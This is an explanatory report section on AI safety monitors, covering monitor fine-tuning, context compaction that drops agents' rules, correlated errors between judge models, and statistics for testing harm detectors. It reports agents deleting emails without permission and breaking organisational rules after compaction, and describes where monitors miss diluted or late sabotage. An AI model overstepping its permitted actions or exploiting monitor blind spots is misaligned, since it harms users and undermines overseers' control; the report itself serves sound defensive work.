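Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 as a monitor and found that the gains from training can be narrow. Training on records with one-line attacks inserted made it much better at finding similar attacks, but not clearly better at finding subtler sabotage late in a long record. Training on artificial company logs made it worse at finding the subtler sabotage. A developer should therefore keep at least one kind of harm out of the training data and use it only for testing.

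### Fresh contexts and lost rules

When earlier verdicts bias later ones, the operator can remove the cause by giving each item a fresh context. If that costs too much, the operator can shuffle the items and include similar numbers that should be judged harmful and harmless. However, Temkit found that balanced batches still changed some verdicts, and real traffic contains so little harm that a balanced batch would consist largely of inserted harmful items.

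An agent can't start a new session for every request, because it needs a record of what it has already done. Many agents instead use compaction, which replaces the older part of a session with a summary when the context window fills up. Like a new session, this interrupts the long context, though only partly. But a monitor that reads only the summary may miss earlier evidence, and the agent may lose the rules it was given.

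In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when a message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100. The summary had omitted the rule in 28 of those 30 sessions. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. In wider tests, summaries kept 17% of such rules on average, while storing the rules separately and attaching them to the summary preserved more than 90%.

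Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern in seven models. None broke a rule while the rule was in the context, but after compaction they did so in 30% of trials. When the software put the rule back after each compaction, violations returned to zero. Violations of an organisation's own rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for things the models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing personal data. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

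When a model fails late in a session, investigators should check whether the software had already compacted the context. If the rule was no longer there, its absence is enough to explain the failure, without dilution or a raised threshold. Rules belong in the system prompt, which many agents preserve during compaction. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations of rules placed there.

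### When a second model helps

Like a second human reader, a second model helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much nine language models add to one another, mostly on deciding whether one statement follows from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture.

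Neither study tested harm detection in long text. But when the same harmful inputs were diluted, nearly all the guard models in *LongGuard* missed many they had previously caught, so two of them would probably share many misses. Two models are more likely to make different errors if one checks the text in chunks and the other checks it whole.

Running the second model on harmful items that the first one missed shows how much the second model adds. If the first misses 10% of harmful items, the pair misses 1% when the second catches 90% of those, but 6% when it catches only 40%.

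Kramár and colleagues reduced the cost of a second reader by using it only for uncertain cases. Their probe settled the clear cases and passed the remaining 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. If the probe gives a diluted passage a very low score, Gemini never receives it and can't correct the mistake.

### Human measures that carry over

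| Human measure | Nearest equivalent for a model | Does the benefit carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of frequent targets | Labelled harmful examples in the context | Perhaps, but changing the threshold is simpler and more predictable |
| Inserted test items | Known harmful items added to the traffic | They measure the model but do not keep it alert |
| Breaks | Clearing or compacting the context | Partly, at the risk of losing evidence and rules |
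| A second reader | A second model | Only if its errors differ |
| Appeals to be careful | Reminders in a monitor's input | Periodic reminders helped with obvious harm but not with subtle harm |
| A chance to correct answers | Asking the model to reconsider | Unknown, but cheap to test |
| Selecting good searchers | Choosing a model by its test results | Yes, if the test includes long text |

Inserted test items are the easiest of these remedies to misread. They may help keep a human screener engaged, but a guard model that processes each message separately has no alertness to maintain.

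Inserted items are still the most practical way to measure a model's hit rate, because at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, people would have to read more than four million real messages to find 435 harmful ones. The software should keep inserted items out of any context the model will use again, because they could change its later verdicts.

### An acceptance test

The test should cover the complete system, including the chunking, the thresholds and the rule for combining verdicts. It should use matched harmful and harmless items at every length the service handles, with padding from the service's own traffic and the harmful passage in varied positions. Some items should split the harmful content into two parts that are too far apart to fit in one chunk.

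Suppose a check misses 5% of harmful items in short text, and the operator wants to know whether it misses 10% in long text. The number of harmful items needed at each length is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With miss rates of 5% and 10%, n is about 435. A test with 100 items at each length would detect this doubling only about a quarter of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" from such a test says very little.

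Using the same harmful passages at both lengths can reduce the number of passages needed. If every passage missed in short text is also missed in long text, about 155 are enough. If the results at the two lengths are unrelated, reusing passages doesn't reduce the number, so planning for 435 is safest.

Even if a check misses none of n harmful items, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is about 3/n. With 435 items that is 0.7%, and showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without a miss. Chen found no violations in 189 trials with reinserted rules. By the same calculation, that result is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1.6%, or more if trials of the same task tend to turn out alike.

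### How often an alarm will be right

A check can pass this test and still produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful, and the check catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million messages would then produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate that low takes about 33,000 harmless items with no false alarms. The few hundred harmless items that are enough to calculate d' are too few to demonstrate it.

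A second check on the flagged messages may be more practical. If it also has a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first check's, it leaves 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Precision rises to 45%, while the overall hit rate falls from 90% to 81%. The gain will be smaller if the two checks tend to flag the same harmless messages.

The operator also needs to know how common harm is, and the share of messages that set off an alarm is a poor guide. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. They give a standard correction:

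prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

If a check with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 1.1% of messages, the estimated prevalence is about 0.11%. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 1.1%, the estimate drops to zero. Dobi and colleagues measure both error rates on samples from the same traffic, because a test set chosen for convenience can give the wrong rates.
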